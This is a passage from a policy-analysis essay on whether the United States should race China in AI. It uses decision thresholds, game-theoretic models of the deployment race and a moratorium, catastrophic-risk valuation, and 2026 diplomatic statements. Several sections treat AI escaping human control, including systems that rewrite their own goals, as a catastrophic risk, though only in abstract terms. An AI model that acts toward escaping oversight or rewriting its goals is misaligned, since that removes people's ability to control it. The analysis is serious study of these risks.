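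If racing a willing rival wastes money but does no other harm, K is zero and the threshold rises to 0.7. If G is below $150 billion, racing is never worthwhile, even against a rival that is certain to race.

A C of $150 billion is on the high side. The low estimate of race-driven spending by the six large American data-centre companies was $39 billion, and export controls cost American suppliers perhaps $10 billion a year in profits. With a C of $50 billion, the threshold would be 0.64.

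### Which input matters most

The next table halves and doubles each input in turn, leaving the other two unchanged.

| Input | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Security gain, G | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Cost of racing, C | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Added harm, K | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The security gain, G, affects the answer most and is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Company accounts and budgets put some limits on the cost of the race, C, but G depends on questions such as whether a seven-month lead would change the outcome of a crisis over Taiwan. Two analysts who agree exactly on C could still recommend opposite policies. If p is 0.5, an analyst who puts G at $250 billion would hold back, and one who puts it at $1 trillion would race.

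G should also exclude benefits that would remain under restraint, such as most of the gain in cyber defence against criminals.

### What verification is worth

At p = 0.5, racing and restraint have the same expected value. If the government knew its rival's type for certain, it would race only against an unwilling rival. It would gain $350 billion half the time, so the knowledge would be worth $175 billion a year. On these numbers, no inspection scheme or intelligence programme that only provides information can be worth more than that.

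Information is most valuable at the threshold, where the government is least sure what to do. At p = 0.2 or p = 0.8, perfect knowledge would be worth $70 billion. Imperfect knowledge is also worth less. At p = 0.5, inspectors who correctly identify either type of rival 90 percent of the time would be worth $140 billion, or $105 billion if they were right 80 percent of the time.

Even 80 percent may be optimistic, because assessments of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

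Inspections can be worth more than the cap if they change the rival's behaviour. A rival that was unwilling to hold back may become willing if it expects inspectors to catch it cheating. The first country then avoids both the cost of racing and any danger that would have remained had it raced. The first country may also gain by opening its own data centres to the rival's inspectors, since a rival that wants restraint still needs evidence that the other side will hold back too.

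### Delay, hedges and learning

The table omits the benefits of AI that restraint would postpone. At the median forecast of AI's contribution to productivity, delaying a tenth of that contribution by one year would cost the United States about $150 billion, which would cancel out C and raise the threshold to 0.71. Delaying a quarter of it would cost about $375 billion. Racing would then be the better choice even against a rival willing to hold back, so a race between two governments in that position would not count as unnecessary.

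Governments also have options between racing and holding back. They can guard trained models against theft, repair software faster, or prepare sites and power connections that they leave unused unless the rival starts racing. Suppose a package of these hedges costs $50 billion a year, provides $300 billion of security against an unwilling rival and does $20 billion of harm against a willing one. At p = 0.5, its expected value is $90 billion, compared with zero for either racing or restraint. It is the best of the three choices when p is between 0.26 and 0.78. Hedging also reduces the value of perfect information about the rival's intentions, from $175 billion to $85 billion at p = 0.5.

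The best choice also depends on the time horizon. According to the one-year table, a government that puts p at 0.4 should race, and by racing for three years it would expect to gain $210 billion. But a year of restraint might reveal whether the rival is willing to hold back, while a year of racing would not, because even a willing rival would race in response. If so, the government would expect to gain $420 billion over the same three years by waiting for a year and then racing only if the rival proved unwilling.

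Waiting has this advantage only if the country can catch up later. If the year's delay reduced the later security gain from $500 billion to below $325 billion a year, racing at once would be better. During an intelligence explosion, a country that waited a year might never catch up.

The government's own conduct also changes p. K covers the harm from racing a willing rival within the year, but not the loss of a willing partner afterwards. At p = 0.45, racing has an expected gain of $35 billion in the first year. But if racing turned a willing rival into a permanent racer, the country would keep paying at least $150 billion a year for an avoidable race. With a 45 percent chance that the rival was willing, the expected loss is about $68 billion in every later year, assuming that the country would otherwise have recognised the rival's willingness by then.

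Restraint can lower p too, because a wavering rival may see a chance to overtake a leader that has slowed down. The sizes of both effects are unknown and could well differ from one Chinese or American administration to the next.

### Why rivals give up the value of waiting

Economists have long found that a company should often delay a risky, irreversible investment, because it may learn something in the meantime that saves it from a mistake. Competition weakens this reason to wait but does not always remove it. If the technology is uncertain enough, two rivals may both hold off.

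In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that AGI is different because a country that waits is not protected from its rival's mistakes. In his model, two countries compete to deploy AGI first. A safe system brings a prize worth V, most or all of it to the winner. An unsafe one costs both countries D, whichever of them built it. If π is the chance that the system is safe, I is the cost of deploying it and the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

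going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

going second: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect a country's decision about whether to let its rival go first. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π.

Suppose deploying a system costs 100, the chance that it is safe is 80 percent, and a disaster would cost each country 1,000. A country would rather go first than second if the prize is worth more than 125, but going first has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 375. If the prize is worth 200, the expected value is −140 for going first and −200 for going second, so both countries rush to deploy even though each expects to lose. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds, here 125 to 375, the suicide region. Doubling the cost of a disaster raises the upper threshold to 625 and leaves the lower one at 125.

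Fear of disaster restrains countries under nuclear deterrence but not in Tan's race, because a country that doesn't launch a nuclear first strike can expect to survive. With the same numbers, a first strike would make sense only if the prize were worth 375, and doubling the harm from nuclear war would raise that threshold to 625.

The incentive is stronger still if each country believes its own system is safer. A government that gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe, and its rival's only 70 percent, would be no worse off deploying a system with no economic value than letting the rival go first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who have all justified building frontier AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. In his model, the people most worried about catastrophe have the strongest incentive to move quickly.

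Sharing the prize would help. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the country that comes second receives 40 percent. Tan's other remedy, making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm, could work for companies, but no court could force the United States or China to pay.

The model is mainly useful for the right-hand column of the decision table, where the rival races regardless. It compares going first with letting the rival go first. Both countries could also wait, and both would gain because further safety research makes a disaster less likely in the model. Tan contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can last if the harm from an AI with the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of being first. The RAND model covers the choice before a race has begun, whereas Tan assumes the rival is accelerating. A government that accepts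 Tan's conclusion is therefore assuming that p is close to zero.

### Catastrophic risk in the comparison

Even a very small risk of death can outweigh all the budget costs of a race. If racing added 0.1 percent to each American's risk of dying in a given year, 340 million people would face that risk. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use and Jones adopts, the expected loss is

0.001 × 340 million × $10 million = $3.4 trillion.

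That is more than 20 times the illustrative C of $150 billion. An added risk of about 1 in 23,000 would match C, and one of 1 in 9,700 would cancel the net gain from racing an unwilling rival.

These figures put a dollar value on lives and do not represent money anyone would pay. A loss of $3.4 trillion equals $10,000 per American, and agencies normally apply the $10 million figure to much smaller risks. The sum also excludes people outside the United States and all future generations, so it could be far too low.

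Racing could prevent deaths as well as cause them, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact value placed on those deaths. A rival unwilling to cooperate might build a less safe system or use its lead to start a war. The table adds or subtracts a 0.1 percent risk in each case and keeps the original values of C, G and K.

| Effect on the risk of death of racing a willing rival | Effect of racing an unwilling rival | Race only if p is below |
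|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 |
| +0.1 points | None | 0.09 |
| +0.1 points | −0.1 points | 0.50 |
| +0.1 points | +0.1 points | Racing never pays |

The second row matches Tan's model, in which a disaster is equally likely whichever country deploys first. The third matches the view of advocates who think American leadership would make AI safer. *The Manhattan Trap* supports the fourth with its argument about war and loss of control. The budget costs hardly affect the choice between these rows. In the third row, reducing C from $150 billion to zero would raise the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.52.

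### A moratorium out of self-interest

Many critics of a moratorium on superintelligence treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues test this view with a two-state model in which both states face a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the winner has raced.

A state prefers to pause only if a catastrophe would be harmful enough, and that threshold depends on what its rival does. The thresholds below come from the paper's formulas and measure the harm relative to the benefit of winning safely, which is set to 1.

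| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, loser gets nothing | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, outcome less predictable | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, loser gets 30% of the prize | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
| Leader with a 95% chance of winning | Always | Always |
| Follower with a 5% chance of winning | Above 3.9 | Above 17.7 |

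For the equal rivals in the first row, whether a state should pause depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause, provided a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, a state should pause only if it sees at least a 79 percent chance that its rival will pause too. If it is five times as bad, a 20 percent chance is enough.

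A state that is far ahead can pause and will probably still win. The follower has much less to lose by racing. If the United States is well ahead, the model suggests that China would be harder to persuade to pause, and that a promise to share the benefits of AI could do more to persuade it than a longer American lead.

Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race, while Roussel and colleagues expect growing fear of losing control to make a moratorium more likely. Their conclusions differ because a state in Roussel's model can reduce the danger by being cautious. If it pauses and still wins, its system is safe. In Tan's model, the danger at deployment is the same whichever state deploys first.

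Roussel assumes that a pause removes all risk of catastrophe, which no one can promise, and that it has no delay cost. Both assumptions favour pausing. The 15 percent figure is also uncertain because the paper bases it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 people, in which AI researchers estimated the overall risk of disaster rather than how much of it a pause would remove. The model also ends as soon as one state builds superintelligence, although the other state might still build its own. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

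Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 as evidence that fear is growing. But their model depends on what leaders believe. In September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. A president with that view will see little risk in racing, whatever researchers and voters think.

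### Is China willing to accept limits?

Chinese leaders say openly that AI could escape human control. In June 2026, Premier Li Qiang warned of serious consequences if governments were too slow to regulate it, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In September, Xi Jinping told Trump in Washington that AI must always remain under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* interprets this as some openness to setting boundaries. Xi repeated the point when they met in Shenzhen in November (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

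Beijing rejected the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow down. On 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by warning against fear-mongering and "vicious competition" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). A day later he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI under control and pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)).

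The two answers are compatible, because Amodei's proposal combined a slowdown with tighter restrictions on China. A refusal of that package is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond if Washington offered to accept the same limits. But Chinese objections go beyond Amodei's terms. Mint reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not supported slowing down for safety. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants evidence and market forces to set the pace, although he also favours mandatory reporting of accidents (Free Press Journal).

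The summits provide only slightly better evidence. In September, the two governments agreed to hold their next exchange on AI by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, and Free Press Journal describes the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. According to VOA, the understanding on military decisions was not in any written statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how that understanding would work in practice. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

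China's willingness may also depend on what its leaders expect from the United States, which has given them little reason for confidence. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November he said that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), days after Washington had tightened its limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese official filling in the same decision table would probably assign the United States a low p.

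Some analysts think China is pursuing a different goal. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in February that Chinese leaders do not see AGI as a winner-take-all prize. He said they expect Chinese industry to catch up, as it did with smartphones and electric cars, even if the United States gets there first. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

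A government with lower ambitions may still be unwilling to accept limits. If it expects to catch up later, it has less reason to race now, and in Roussel's model a smaller penalty for losing makes a pause more attractive. But the same government may see no reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres or to give up the right to build stronger models when it is ready.

Official statements should therefore move p only a little, because an unwilling government would make most of them too. Suppose a willing government would call for human control 95 percent of the time and an unwilling one 80 percent of the time. Hearing the call should then raise p from 0.40 to only 0.44. If a willing government would accept inspectors half the time and an unwilling one only 5 percent of the time, accepting them should raise p from 0.40 to 0.87. These percentages are invented, but they show why a concession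 that an unwilling government would be reluctant to make is stronger evidence than a series of speeches.

The answer also depends on which limit is proposed. On the public record, p looks low for a general slowdown, which prominent Chinese advisers reject and Washington has not offered. It is probably higher for a ban on systems that rewrite their own goals, since Gao Wen has said he would restrict those. The incident channel would test both governments while requiring little of either. Gong has proposed that they start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report to the other.
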